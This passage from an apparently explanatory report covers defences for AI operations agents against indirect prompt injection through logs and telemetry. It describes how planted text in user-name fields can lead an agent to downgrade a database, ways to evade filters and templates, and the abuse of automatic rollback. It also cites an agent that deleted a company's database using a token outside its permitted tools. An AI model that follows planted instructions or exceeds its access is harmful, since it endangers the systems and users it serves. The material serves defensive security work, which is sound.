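However, Bilal and colleagues warn that logs drift as code, dependencies and deployment habits change, and that templates can go out of date. Suppose the lamp shop's checkout team rewords an error message in version 43, and the old template no longer matches it. AIOpsShield alters only records that match a template, so the new message reaches the agent with the visitor's text intact, and the team gets no warning.

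A team could repeat the setup for every release, as it does with other automated tests. Crawling and fuzzing are easy to repeat, but someone should also check the new patterns, and a team with 132 templates and several releases a day may not keep up with the checking.

Repeating the setup would still miss some records. The test applications had no faults during the experiments, so they did not write the messages that appear only when something breaks. If the lamp shop's payment service logs the customer's delivery note only when the payment company times out, the fuzzer will see that record only if the timeout happens during setup. The agent, however, reads the logs mostly during incidents. Text can also reach the logs late. A product review might sit in a database until a nightly job fails on it and logs it, hours after the search for the marker has ended.

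A stricter filter would hide any record that matches no template. This would close most of these gaps, but the team would need templates for all telemetry, including records that outsiders can't influence. An unfamiliar error message would stay hidden until someone wrote a template for it, and during an outage that message is often the one that explains the fault.

### Text without a regular structure

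The filter also requires telemetry with enough structure for software to split it into parts. Metrics and traces usually have this structure, and ordinary log lines often do because programs write them by filling values into fixed templates. Pasquini and colleagues found that their patterns handled all the tainted records in the three test applications, but they acknowledge that other applications may produce records with no structure that a pattern can capture.

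Some of LogJack's sources are of this kind. Incident reports are mostly prose, and software build output comes mostly from many different programs, so a planted "remediation" paragraph in either has no fixed words around it. Long error traces are also hard to filter, because one service may copy another's whole error message, with the user's text somewhere inside.

The example pattern in the paper accepts any character in a user name except a line break. If an application is open to classic log injection, a line break in a user name splits one record into pieces that no longer match the pattern. AIOpsShield's instructions to the language model warn about this, but the paper reports no test of this case. Escaping line breaks before the comparison would be a simple precaution.

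The agent can also break the structure. An agent with a command line can print only part of each log line or list the ten most common messages, and a pattern that expects a complete line would not match that output. This was evidently not a common problem in the experiments, since the attacks failed even though the test agents had a command line, but nobody has tested it deliberately.

### Faults that depend on what the user typed

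Pasquini and colleagues also assume that diagnosing an incident rarely requires text from users. That is probably true of most infrastructure faults, such as a full disk or an expired certificate, but some faults occur only with certain input. A search might crash on product names that contain an apostrophe. A surge of missing-page errors might come from one broken link in a newsletter, which the referrer would identify. If only an old version of the shop's phone app fails, the User-Agent line may name that version.

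With the filter in place, the agent would see that all the failures share the label Useragent#42, which is a strong clue, but not which user agent the label stands for. It could report the label for an engineer to look up, so it can't repair such a fault alone. The product also has to keep the list of labels where the engineer can find it.

Some values could safely stay visible. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) proposes extracting only the data an agent needs from a tool's result, in a strict format that a planted instruction cannot satisfy. A six-digit product number can't carry a false diagnosis, so the filter could show it and hide anything else in that field. The filter could also give the length of the hidden text or note that it contains an apostrophe. Nobody seems to have tested this on telemetry, and it wouldn't help with free-form fields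 such as the User-Agent.

Filtering is hardest for security incidents, because the attacker's text is the evidence. An agent deciding whether someone is trying to break into the lamp shop's database through the search box needs to know what the person typed. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* argues that a crafted string should appear word for word in the investigation report, because "suppressing evidence is its own failure". Pasquini and colleagues expect their attacks to work on agents that investigate intrusions, but AIOpsShield would suit those agents much less well than it suits agents that repair outages.

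### Inputs other than telemetry

AIOpsShield does not protect an agent against someone who poisons inputs other than telemetry. Pasquini and colleagues give the example of a malicious tool in the agent's toolbox, whose output AIOpsShield never sampled during setup. Runbooks, tickets and chat messages are also unprotected. The agent needs to read their free text, so AIOpsShield can't hide it.

Even data from inside the cluster can contain text written by outsiders. An agent that opens a database table to investigate a fault will read customers' reviews and addresses. Podala Narasimha lists the annotations on Kubernetes resources, free-form notes attached to a workload, among the places where someone with limited access could plant instructions. The filter checks the output of shell commands only against templates that came from telemetry.

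### An attacker who knows about the filter

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published an adaptive attack on AIOpsShield, meaning one designed with the filter in mind. Other defences are now tested against adaptive attacks. *Kairos* (2026) presents a defence that restricts what agents can do, and its evaluation includes AutoDojo, a benchmark in which a language model rewrites each of 389 injections over six rounds to get past the defence.

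Rewording the malicious text would achieve little against AIOpsShield, because the filter doesn't depend on the text's meaning. Attackers would instead look for a field that the templates miss. Pasquini and colleagues consider this unlikely to work after a thorough setup, because the defender has the source code and the attacker usually doesn't. Outside attackers also can't see the logs, so they get little feedback on which requests got through.

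This argument works well for a private application with a stable code base. It is weaker for a company whose systems are built on open-source software, because an attacker can install the same software, send it unusual requests and read the resulting logs. Pasquini and colleagues accept that the attacker may then know as much about the application as the defender. The defender also has to cover every field in every release, because the attacker needs only one unprotected field. A convincing test would give a separate team the source code and the templates, and count how many unprotected fields they found in a week.

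### Marking text by its source

A system can show user text to the model and mark it as untrusted instead of hiding it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* tested simple versions of this on GPT-4o-mini, which had to classify security logs, summarise them or recommend a response. The first defence put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were data to analyse, not orders. Another added a scrubber that deleted suspicious phrases. The last used the tags but limited the model to a few fixed answers.

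The average success rate across all attacks fell from 26.6% to 11.8% at best. This average makes the defence look better than it is, because two of the four kinds of attack, direct orders and text disguised as code, hardly ever worked even without a defence. The right-hand column gives the average for the other two kinds, false claims of authority and forged log markers, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

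| Defence | All four kinds of attack | The two kinds that worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 51% |
| Tags and a warning | 17.3% | 33% |
| Tags, a warning and a phrase scrubber | 13.2% | 22% |
| Tags, a warning and fixed answers | 11.8% | 24% |

Marking therefore helped, but the two effective kinds of attack still succeeded in more than a fifth of cases under every defence. Models newer than GPT-4o-mini probably follow such marks better. None of the attacks was a planted diagnosis, though. A model that follows the warning will ignore instructions in a user name, but it might still treat the name as evidence, so a planted diagnosis could still mislead it.

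*Agentic Cloud Decoys* specifies a more thorough version. It divides cloud logs into fields that the provider generates, such as the identity behind a request, and fields that the client supplies, such as file names. Software shortens the client's fields, neutralises control characters, and puts the fields in a separate region of the prompt that the instructions describe as data. The code that links related events uses only hashes of these fields. The prototype does not yet include most of this, so there are no results. Dividing the fields this way would suit operations agents well because it does not depend on the wording of log messages.

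Labels of this kind are useful only if attackers cannot forge them and later steps keep them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews the evidence on both problems. In one study, a single planted line defeated a simple check of where text came from in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The software around the model can address this by attaching the label when a tool returns its result and ignoring any label inside the text. In another study, software that condensed agents' memories kept the claims but lost the limits on their sources in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. The lamp shop's agent might read "a visitor's request blamed the database version" and later recall only "the database version is to blame".

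Some systems go further and stop untrusted text from influencing the agent's decisions at all. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) surveys several of them. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate channels, and CaMeL separates the sequence of steps an agent takes from the data it handles. Fides labels each piece of data for trust and secrecy and enforces those labels while the agent runs. It can also keep a tool's output in a variable that the agent passes along without reading, similar to how AIOpsShield replaces a name with User#12.

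These designs best suit tasks whose steps are known before the untrusted data arrives. For example, an agent asked to email a report to a colleague can follow a fixed plan whatever the report contains. But an agent investigating an outage chooses each query based on the results of the last, and Pasquini and colleagues doubt that defences based on expected behaviour extend to such open-ended work.

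Trust labels also spread through summaries. Shah and Kathrotia point out that if a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one untrusted record makes the whole summary untrusted. Nearly every investigation of a public website includes a web server log, so a strict rule against acting on untrusted data would forbid almost every repair. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the source of each claim. With the second method, the lamp shop's agent could still propose a database downgrade, but the proposal would include a note that its only support is text from a visitor.

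## Checking a proposed change before it reaches production

If a filter misses one field, the agent may adopt a false diagnosis and propose the repair the attacker wanted. The operator can still stop the repair before it is applied. In a propose-commit split, the model may draft a change, but only a separate component that the agent cannot bypass may apply it.

Bilal and colleagues divide an agent's tools to match. Read tools fetch evidence, propose tools produce reports and drafts of changes, and execute tools alter a live system. Before any execute tool runs, a gate makes a decision:

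*g*(*a*, *E*, Π, *I*) ∈ {allow, deny}

Here *a* is the proposed action, *E* the evidence the agent collected, Π the organisation's policy, and *I* a set of invariants, the properties a change must preserve.

The check on a proposed change has to run outside the model because the text that misled the agent's diagnosis is still in its context when it reviews its own plan. A second model that reads the same report may be misled too. Ordinary software can compare a version number with a list, and the wording of a log can't change the result. Podala Narasimha therefore designs every control assuming that the attacker already chooses the agent's tools and arguments.

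The credentials have to be outside the agent too. In *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for controlling agents' changes, a gateway holds the target system's credentials and the agent holds none. He and Yu warn that operators must also find and close every other route to that system, including shells, remote sessions, sub-agents and old tokens. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token from an unrelated file, so a gate on its approved tools would not have received the request.

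### The list of permitted actions

In the lamp shop attack described earlier, someone causes errors with broken requests and blames them on an incompatible database release. The agent acts on this false explanation and proposes rolling the database back from release 8 to release 5, which has a published security hole. The first gate checks the type of action against a list.

A short enough list of allowed actions stops the downgrade immediately. Koutidis and colleagues built such a system for security monitoring, modelled on the open-source platform Wazuh. Instead of writing commands, their model supplies an argument, such as an IP address, and picks one of six intents: block an IP address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that the system's manager has prepared. The manager checks that the intent is on the list and that the argument has the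 right format, then fills in a fixed template for the operating system. Before the command is sent, software checks its program against a list of allowed ones and scans for characters that could add a second command. None of the six intents can change a database version unless someone has prepared a script for it.

The researchers tested this on a live installation with 54 injected alerts from three kinds of attack. The model produced 41 proposed actions:

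| Attack | Alerts | Proposed actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing over remote login | 26 | 36 to block an address | Right intent and right target, even with an injected instruction in one alert |
| A program opening a remote shell | 14 | 1 to kill a process | Right intent, wrong target |
| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | 4 to block an address | Wrong intent; disabling the user was expected |

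Koutidis and colleagues conclude that the design limited the effects of both kinds of mistake, because the format check would have rejected the wrong target and the wrong intent was still a safe, listed action. However, the system ran in manual mode and sent none of the 41 actions to a machine, so the test gives more evidence about what the model proposes when its choices are limited than about what would have happened on the endpoints.

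The design stops an attacker from writing commands, but the attacker can still influence which intent and argument the model chooses, as the researchers acknowledge. In the account-misuse alerts, the model blocked whichever address stood out in the log. An attacker who got the address of the shop's payment company into a log might have that address blocked instead, since it is valid.

An operations agent needs a longer list of allowed actions, because it has to repair things as well as contain intruders. *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a Kubernetes controller whose planner, either a language model or fixed rules, can only submit typed actions, which have a fixed name and fixed fields that software can check. On a four-machine cluster, the controller chose to roll back the faulty release in all ten runs where a release was the cause, five for each of two kinds of fault.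 Kubernetes' standard autoscaler either made more copies of the faulty release or did nothing. Ten runs is a small sample, but it shows that a planner limited to a closed list can still choose the correct repair.

If rollback is on the list and the tool accepts any version number, the move to release 5 passes. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for operations agents, offers a narrower tool that returns one deployment to its previous revision. With that tool, an attacker could at most force a return to release 7, and would benefit only if that release had a vulnerability they could exploit. The benchmark also requires the agent to cite an incident it has already reported before each guarded action. This is a weaker obstacle, because an agent that accepts a false diagnosis will report the incident and can then cite it.

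### Policy written as code

The next step is to check the content of the change against rules. Kubernetes' permission system can allow an account to edit a workload, but it cannot allow some edits and forbid others. Policy as code can make that distinction, using short programs that read the proposed change and decide whether to allow it. Podala Narasimha recommends running these checks both at a gateway that handles all of the agent's tool calls and inside Kubernetes. The check inside Kubernetes still applies if an attacker steals the agent's token and bypasses the gateway.

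Podala Narasimha's example policy for Kubernetes blocks three kinds of change from an agent: edits in the system's or the agents' namespaces, deletions of workloads, and scaling a workload to zero copies. Moving a database to release 5 is none of these, so the policy would allow it. The example gateway policy is stricter because it blocks anything it does not list, and it lists no tool for changing a version. Under that policy, the agent could only open a pull request, a proposed edit to the shop's stored configuration that a person reviews before it takes effect.

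A rule that sets a minimum release for each component would stop the downgrade, and so would a rule that checks the proposed release against a catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Neither rule helps if the vulnerability is unpublished, or if the attacker asks for a weaker setting instead of an older release. Checking for the maker's signature would not stop the downgrade, since an old official release is probably signed too.

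Requiring independent evidence may work better against planted diagnoses. Bilal and colleagues argue that tickets, runbooks and similar material must not directly authorise a privileged action, and that the agent should confirm any lead against independent operational evidence. For the lamp shop, the policy could refuse any change supported only by text that a visitor wrote. The agent would then need a database error or a compatibility test to back its claim, and it would not find one. This requires reliable labels showing where each piece of evidence came from, which few systems have.

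Tests of policy gates tend to show that a gate enforces its rules, not that the rules are right. *KedgeFlow* includes a deliberately permissive policy, under which the gateway authorised an undesirable change. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026), the component that executes actions ignores other agents' claims of approval and determines permission itself. It let through no unsafe actions, but in the main experiments its policy was a copy of the correct answers. An organisation with no rule about old database releases would get much less protection.

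### Invariant checks

The third gate predicts the state of the system after the change and tests whether the essential properties still hold. Network engineers already do this with software that calculates from a proposed configuration whether two machines can still reach each other. For cloud applications, Bilal and colleagues suggest four conditions:

- Pr(*L*₉₉ ≤ *L*ₘₐₓ) ≥ 1 − ε: the response time that 99% of requests meet will very probably stay under its limit.
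- *B* ≥ *B*ₘᵢₙ: enough of the error budget remains, meaning the amount of failure that the service's target still allows.
- |*U*| ≤ βₘₐₓ: the change affects no more than a set number of users.
- Every critical service stays reachable.

The four conditions concern availability and speed, and downgrading the database to an old release that works harms neither. The downgrade satisfies the first, second and fourth conditions. The third might catch it, because every customer of the shop depends on the database, but the same limit would block every legitimate change to the database. The most likely technical obstacle is that release 5 can't read data that release 8 wrote. A trial on a copy of the database would reveal that, but the shop would then be rejecting the change for incompatibility rather than for its security risk. To catch the security problem, the shop would have to add an invariant,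 for example that no component reachable from the internet has a known critical vulnerability.

Bilal and colleagues present these conditions as proposals, not as common practice. They add that even a sound checker covers only the properties in its model, and that stale evidence or a defect in the checker can still let a bad change through. For network changes they also propose a risk score:

Risk = α · Blast + β · Novelty + γ · (1 − Coverage)

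Blast is the potential impact of a change, novelty is its distance from changes known to be safe, and coverage is how well existing tests exercise the parts it affects. The agent may act alone only if the change scores below a threshold. Rolling back three releases would probably score high on novelty if the organization normally rolls back one, so the decision would go to a person.

### Human approval

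An engineer who receives the request may see a false cause surrounded by true details, as in the reports that Pasquini and colleagues' attacks produced. To reject the request, the engineer would have to notice that a visitor's text is the only thing linking the errors to the database, possibly at three in the morning while customers are complaining.

One experiment has measured how people respond to approval prompts, though it did not involve on-call engineers or planted diagnoses. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny the actions of an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them on unsafe requests. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless by themselves. In one, the agent asked to send an approved auditor a file containing raw invoice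 rows that the user had said not to share.

The researchers divided the volunteers among four versions of the prompt. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined the relevant steps into one statement of what the action would do, with links to the evidence.

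| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Organising that information added a further gain of 8.3 percentage points, but this could be due to chance because the 95% interval, after adjustment, runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Where the violation depended on several linked steps, the last two versions each led to seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

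These figures don't apply directly to an operations team. Engineers know their systems better than unpaid volunteers know an invented office, which should help them. But half of the study's requests were unsafe, and a reviewer who sees an attack once a year has far less reason to look closely. The study also tested whether people could spot a conflict with an instruction they could read. A planted diagnosis doesn't violate any instruction, so the engineer must judge whether it is true.

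Repeated prompts probably make people worse reviewers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that damage users' files, found that problems with user review contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little, for instance by showing a command but not its effect (some reports had both problems). The paper links automatic approval to fatigue, since users who leave it off could face hundreds of prompts per session. Incident reports can't show how often careful reviewers prevented harm, because those cases are rarely reported.

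Sending only the risky actions to a person is difficult because people disagree about which ones are risky. Reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) labelled 125 actions of coding agents and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a team sets its threshold by one engineer's judgement, another engineer will therefore disagree with some of the resulting decisions.

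Bilal and colleagues want reviewers to receive a structured bundle instead of a chat transcript. It contains the exact change, its preconditions, the check results, a limited rollout plan, the conditions for undoing the change, and pointers to the evidence. For the downgrade, the pointers would be the most useful part, because an engineer who followed them would find the sentence about the incompatible release in a user-name field. Hossain and colleagues also tested software that tracks where data came from, and used it to block actions instead of informing a person. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations and cut one agent's completed unsafe actions from 43.3% to 5.0%. Those violations were forbidden data flows, however. Tracking cannot establish that a diagnosis is false, but it could show the engineer that the diagnosis came from a visitor.

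### From the approved change to the executed one

An engineer's approval protects production only if the system executes exactly the approved change, and only once. According to He and Yu, this can fail in three ways. A compromised agent can get approval to take a test machine out of service, then use that approval to target a production machine. Two tasks can use the same approval at the same time. Or a reply can get lost, so the agent repeats a change that had already worked.

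To prevent an approved change from being altered or run twice, *KedgeFlow* freezes the request before approval and issues a signed permission for that action, target and set of parameters. The permission refers to a single-use allowance in a shared store, which the gateway marks as used before it sends the change. If the reply gets lost, the allowance stays used, and the system looks for evidence of the outcome instead of trying again. In tests by He and Yu, 6,560 simultaneous attempts to claim 82 allowances produced exactly one success for each. The tests ran on a single machine against a mock target, so they don't show whether the method survives crashes and network failures in a real cluster.

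An agent can execute one approved action several times even if each approval has a single-use token. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which this happened when agents replanned, retried or resumed after a crash, because each attempt received a fresh token. The remedy is to count executions per approval in a store outside the agent's conversation.

An approval can also become outdated. If the engineer approves the downgrade half an hour after the agent proposed it, the errors may have stopped or a colleague may have released a fix. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) therefore treats any early check as provisional and repeats it when the change is made. In *Authority at Commit Time* (2026), the agent lists the facts its proposal depends on, and the service that applies changes rejects the proposal if any of them is no longer current. This would stop a downgrade whose reason no longer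 holds, but not one whose reason was never true if the service only checks that the log entry still exists.

### Limited first rollout and automatic rollback

A canary release of the downgrade might start with one copy of the database that serves a fraction of the catalogue searches. If that copy crashes or slows down, the rollout stops. Release 5 would cause neither problem, because a security hole doesn't affect response times until someone exploits it.

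The result depends on what the shop compares. Suppose the attacker stops sending broken requests once the rollout begins. Errors then drop on the downgraded copy, so the change passes a rule that requires only "no worse than before". But errors drop equally on the copies still running release 8, so the downgrade achieved nothing and would fail a rule that requires the changed copy to do better than the unchanged ones. This stricter rule also catches harmless but useless repairs, though it would be harder to apply to a single database that cannot run two releases side by side.

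After the full rollout, automatic rollback can undo a change that causes trouble. *ARBITER* records the state before an action and restores it if a trigger fires within an observation window. Podala Narasimha adds a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and calls a person when repairs of the same object repeatedly fail, when policy repeatedly refuses the agent's actions, or when a change does not improve the signal that started the incident. The breaker would trip if an attacker kept sending the broken requests after the change, because the signal would not improve. If the attacker stops sending them, the shop's signal improves and neither mechanism reacts.

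If someone discovers the downgrade later, a rollback restores the release, but the attacker still has any data already copied. Orders written under release 5 may also need conversion. Shah and Kathrotia point out that a system must also undo the agent's unconfirmed memory entries, or the agent may later retrieve the diagnosis that caused the problem.

Automatic rollback could also help an attacker who plants no text. If the shop installs a security update and the error rate jumps within the observation window, the trigger restores the vulnerable release. An outsider who knows when the update is due could cause that jump by sending broken requests. No published test seems to cover this attack. Comparing the updated copies with ones that have not yet received the update would make it harder, because the requests would raise errors on both.

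### The operational assurance contract

Bilal and colleagues combine these gates into what they call an operational assurance contract. It specifies what a system must provide at each level *k* of autonomy:

*C*ₖ = (*T*ₖ, *R*ₖ, *G*ₖ, *U*ₖ, *B*ₖ)

The terms are the permitted tools, the evidence the agent must collect, the gates, the duties for rollout, rollback and audit, and the budgets.

| Level | Tools | Required evidence | Gates | Rollout, rollback and audit | Budgets and success criteria |
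|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search, summarise, suggest queries | Observations with sources and dates | Redaction, citations, rate limits | Evidence record; no rollout | Limited tool calls, few false citations |
| Analyst | Also diagnostic tools and telemetry queries | Competing hypotheses, pointers to evidence, checks for contradictions | Stopping rules, escalation, no unsupervised changes | Record of queries and discarded hypotheses, handover to a person | Limited time, correct localisation, honest uncertainty |
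| Planner-executor | Also drafts of changes, and a few approved ways to apply them | The exact change, preconditions, risk estimate, proof that rollback is possible | Policy and invariant checks, least privilege | Staged rollout, rollback plan, signed record, observation window | Limited risk and time, no violated invariant |
| Closed loop | Continuous reading, and changes within a narrow set | Trigger condition, monitor state, evidence of recovery | Strict limits on actions, automatic rollback, periodic audits | Signed action log, rollback record, review of repeated actions | Limited frequency of actions, stable behaviour over time |

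A run that fixes the fault still fails the contract unless it collected all the required evidence, stayed within budget, passed the gate for every executed action, and met the requirements for rollout, rollback and audit. The lamp shop's downgrade belongs to the third level, where the agent would have to prove before acting that the shop can return to release 8.

The contract is a template, and Bilal and colleagues do not claim that any system fulfils it. Of their 185 records, only 28 evaluate a language model on an operations task, and 13 of those are working systems: one copilot, seven analysts and five planner-executors. Systems with more authority had less evidence from real operations. The copilot and five of the seven analysts were connected to production, but only one of the five planner-executors was an operational case. None of the 13 is an independently assured closed loop, and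 none was tested through the whole chain of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback.

These counts are too small to support percentages, and the team members did not code the records independently. The counts do support the claim that most public evidence for the gates is about individual parts, and often comes from older software without a language model.

### A zero-trust harness for cloud engineering

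Shah and Kathrotia cite one system that combines more of these parts. Sakhinana and Runkana, of Tata Research Development and Design Centre, built a "zero-trust harness", in which the software around the model checks every external action without relying on the model's account of it. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Agentic Cloud Engineering* (2026), which summarizes their paper, the agent has its own cryptographic identity and a list of tools, and a separate policy engine decides on each request. The agent cannot declare a step finished. Software runs a check, such as querying Kubernetes to see whether the new copies are running, and moves on only if the check passes. Each run may use at most 20 recovery attempts, 120 minutes, 500 tool calls and 10 million tokens.

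The researchers tested agents on 140 cloud-engineering tasks under six failure conditions each, for 840 runs. The share of tasks that passed all checks ranged from 56.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 95.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. With every model, all runs ended within their limits and no step advanced without evidence. When the researchers let the model report its own success instead, four invalid steps got through. Without the recovery loop, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 12.9% of tasks, so retry limits need to allow many retries.

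The harness refused every unauthorised request and allowed 139 of 140 authorised ones. Daniel Vaughan attributes the one wrong refusal to a misconfigured role. These results cover failures and missing permissions, but the summary does not describe an attacker who plants a plausible reason for an authorised change. The evidence checks test whether a deployment runs, and release 5 of the lamp shop's database would run.

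### The price of the gates

Waiting for an engineer to approve a change takes longer than reading the request. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the better prompts added about 17 to 22 seconds to the median decision time, while waking an engineer may take many minutes. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of repair times for the same agent with and without approval.

An agent limited to a closed list of actions can resolve fewer incidents. Koutidis and colleagues note that their vocabulary favours containment, and that patching or rolling back a configuration would need a longer list or a person. In Takayama's test with the deleted firewall rule, AWS's list kept the agent from resolving the incident. Each action added to handle such incidents is also one more that a deceived agent could take.

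Gates also block good changes. A rule against releases with known vulnerabilities would block an emergency rollback to last month's version if someone had since published a minor flaw in it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) examines the same problem in checks that reject a proposal because something has changed since the agent last looked. It compares several such checks on thousands of proposals from language models. The method in *Authority at Commit Time* reduces these rejections by ignoring changes to anything the proposal does not depend on.

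Human reviewers also refuse legitimate changes, and because attacks are rare, these refusals add up. Suppose one in 1,000 proposed changes is an attack and engineers behave like the volunteers. With the short description, they would refuse about 83 legitimate changes and have a 45% chance of stopping the attack. With the combined consequence, they would refuse about 142 and have a 76% chance. That is roughly 190 more legitimate changes refused for each additional attack stopped. This figure is rough because experienced engineers would probably refuse fewer legitimate changes, and because the two prompts differed by only seven refusals out of 120 decisions. Some refusals would also be useful, since many repairs that agents propose do not work.

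An attacker might use the checks on proposed changes to prevent a repair. If the agent may attempt only a set number of changes per hour, someone who triggers a few false alarms could use up the allowance before a real fault occurs. Setting a separate limit for each service would reduce this risk.

Operators can focus human review on changes where a mistake is hard to undo. Podala Narasimha's scheme gives agents read access and lets them draft changes in every environment. It requires approval for direct changes only in production, where it forbids deletions. The lamp shop could go further and let the agent restart a catalogue service without asking, since a needless restart takes a few seconds. It would always send a change of database release to an engineer, with the source of every claim that supports the change.

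## Auditing agents and testing them under attack

Suppose the lamp shop's database goes back to release 5 after all, and an engineer notices two weeks later. The engineer has to find out whether the agent made a mistake or an outsider deceived it. If it was a mistake, the team can restore release 8 and improve the agent's instructions. If it was an attack, the team must also assume that someone has used the security hole, so it has to replace passwords and look for an intruder.

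### What an investigator needs to know

To tell whether an attack or a mistake led the agent to propose the downgrade, the engineer needs to know what text the agent read beforehand, where each piece came from, which calls followed, and who or what authorised them. The agent's report is not enough, because an agent that adopts a planted diagnosis restates it in its own words. If the claim about an incompatible release appears only in a user-name field, an outsider almost certainly planted it. If the claim comes from an outdated runbook that a colleague wrote in good faith, or appears in nothing the agent read, the agent made a mistake.

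Even a complete record shows only that the agent read a text before acting, not that the text caused the action. The engineer could test for a causal link by running the agent several times on the same evidence, with and without the suspicious line.

Bilal and colleagues say such records should include at least the policy version, the evidence retrieved and its origin, every tool call with its arguments and output, the proposed and executed changes, and the results of the checks that allowed them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adds hashes of the agent's own software and its tools. In a case like the Amazon Q Developer compromise, where the hostile prompt arrived in an update, those hashes would identify the altered version. The paper leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between models and versions. Little is lost, because a model's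 account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, as was the "confession" in the PocketOS case.

Ordinary logs often lack these facts. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through software that checks for rule violations. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, and the software flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

Separate fields also make records easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the policy check on a destructive command. A text search of plain logs returned 79 matches, one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one. The researchers planted the failure and wrote the queries themselves, so a real investigation would probably be harder.

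### Hashes, labels and pointers

Storing every model request in full takes a lot of space because the agent's software resends the whole conversation at every step. If an investigation has 100 steps and each adds 10 kilobytes of tool output, the requests total about 50 megabytes (10 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) kilobytes), although they contain only one megabyte of distinct tool output. Full copies also collect passwords and customer data in one place.

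A smaller record stores each text once and afterwards refers to it by a hash, a label and a pointer. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. The label gives the text's source and how far to trust it, and the pointer gives the location of the full copy. The engineer can then confirm that a line in the log store is exactly the one the agent read, and that a visitor supplied part of it. Shah and Kathrotia estimate about half a megabyte for a run with a thousand records.

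Nobody can turn a hash back into text, though, so if the lamp shop deletes its logs after ten days, an engineer who investigates on day 14 has only the hash of the missing line. The shop should therefore keep copies of the entries its agent read, and keep them longer than its other logs. Shah and Kathrotia would keep any text that reaches the agent's memory for as long as that memory exists. The copies also need protection. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an operator can disclose some events without exposing the others.

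### State-transfer auditing

Most agent logs record model calls and tool calls, but Shah and Kathrotia argue that many failures happen when the harness, the code that runs between model calls, moves information from one place to another. They distinguish four places: the model's working context, the full history of the session, the memory that persists between sessions, and the environment the agent acts on. Eight kinds of transfer move information between these places or pass work to another agent, and the harness records each one. The table applies the eight kinds to the lamp shop.

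| Transfer | Possible failure at the lamp shop | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: tool output enters the context | A log line contains a visitor's false diagnosis | Source, trust label, hash, and the call that fetched it |
| Context assembly: the harness loads rules, tool descriptions and memories | A supplier has altered a tool description | Hashes of everything loaded |
| Compaction: a summary replaces older steps | The summary omits "ask before changing the database" | Constraints kept and dropped, pointer to the full text |
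| Memory write: the agent saves a note | The note repeats the visitor's claim | Sources, trust label, and who wrote it |
| Consolidation: software merges notes | The merged note no longer mentions the visitor | Original notes and how much authority they had |
| Action: the agent changes something | The agent downgrades the database | Arguments, the inputs behind them, the approval and how often the agent has used it |
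| Rollback: the harness restores an earlier state | Release 8 returns, but the false note stays in memory | Identifiers of every restored snapshot |
| Delegation: the agent passes work to a sub-agent | The sub-agent receives permissions it does not need | The task, the permissions and the result |

Shah and Kathrotia take the evidence for these failures from other studies. In one, software that condensed conversations kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. In another, agents abandoned a line of work and removed it from the prompt, but the model server still held computations from that text, and these changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

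To test the design, the researchers built the harness software and ran 240 multi-step sequences through it. Half were harmless, and half contained one of six kinds of fault, such as a forged source label, an approval used again after a rollback, or a summary that dropped a constraint. They compared their records with a log of only the tool calls and with OpenTelemetry's standard tracing format for AI applications.

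| Log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry tracing | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Removing the fields that link each piece of text to its source cut correct tracing from 98.3% to 48.3%. The same fields would connect the downgrade to the user name. The records added little overhead. They averaged 524 bytes each, and writing one typically took 12 to 22 microseconds, or 82 for compaction.

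The comparison strongly favours the new records because the researchers chose faults that match the records' fields, and the other two logs have no place for most of that information. The researchers also acknowledge that they have not yet tested the design on live models in production. A planted diagnosis is harder to detect than most of these faults because the resulting downgrade may break no rule. The records would then trigger no alarm, but the engineer could still use them to trace the claim afterwards.

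### Who can write to the audit trail

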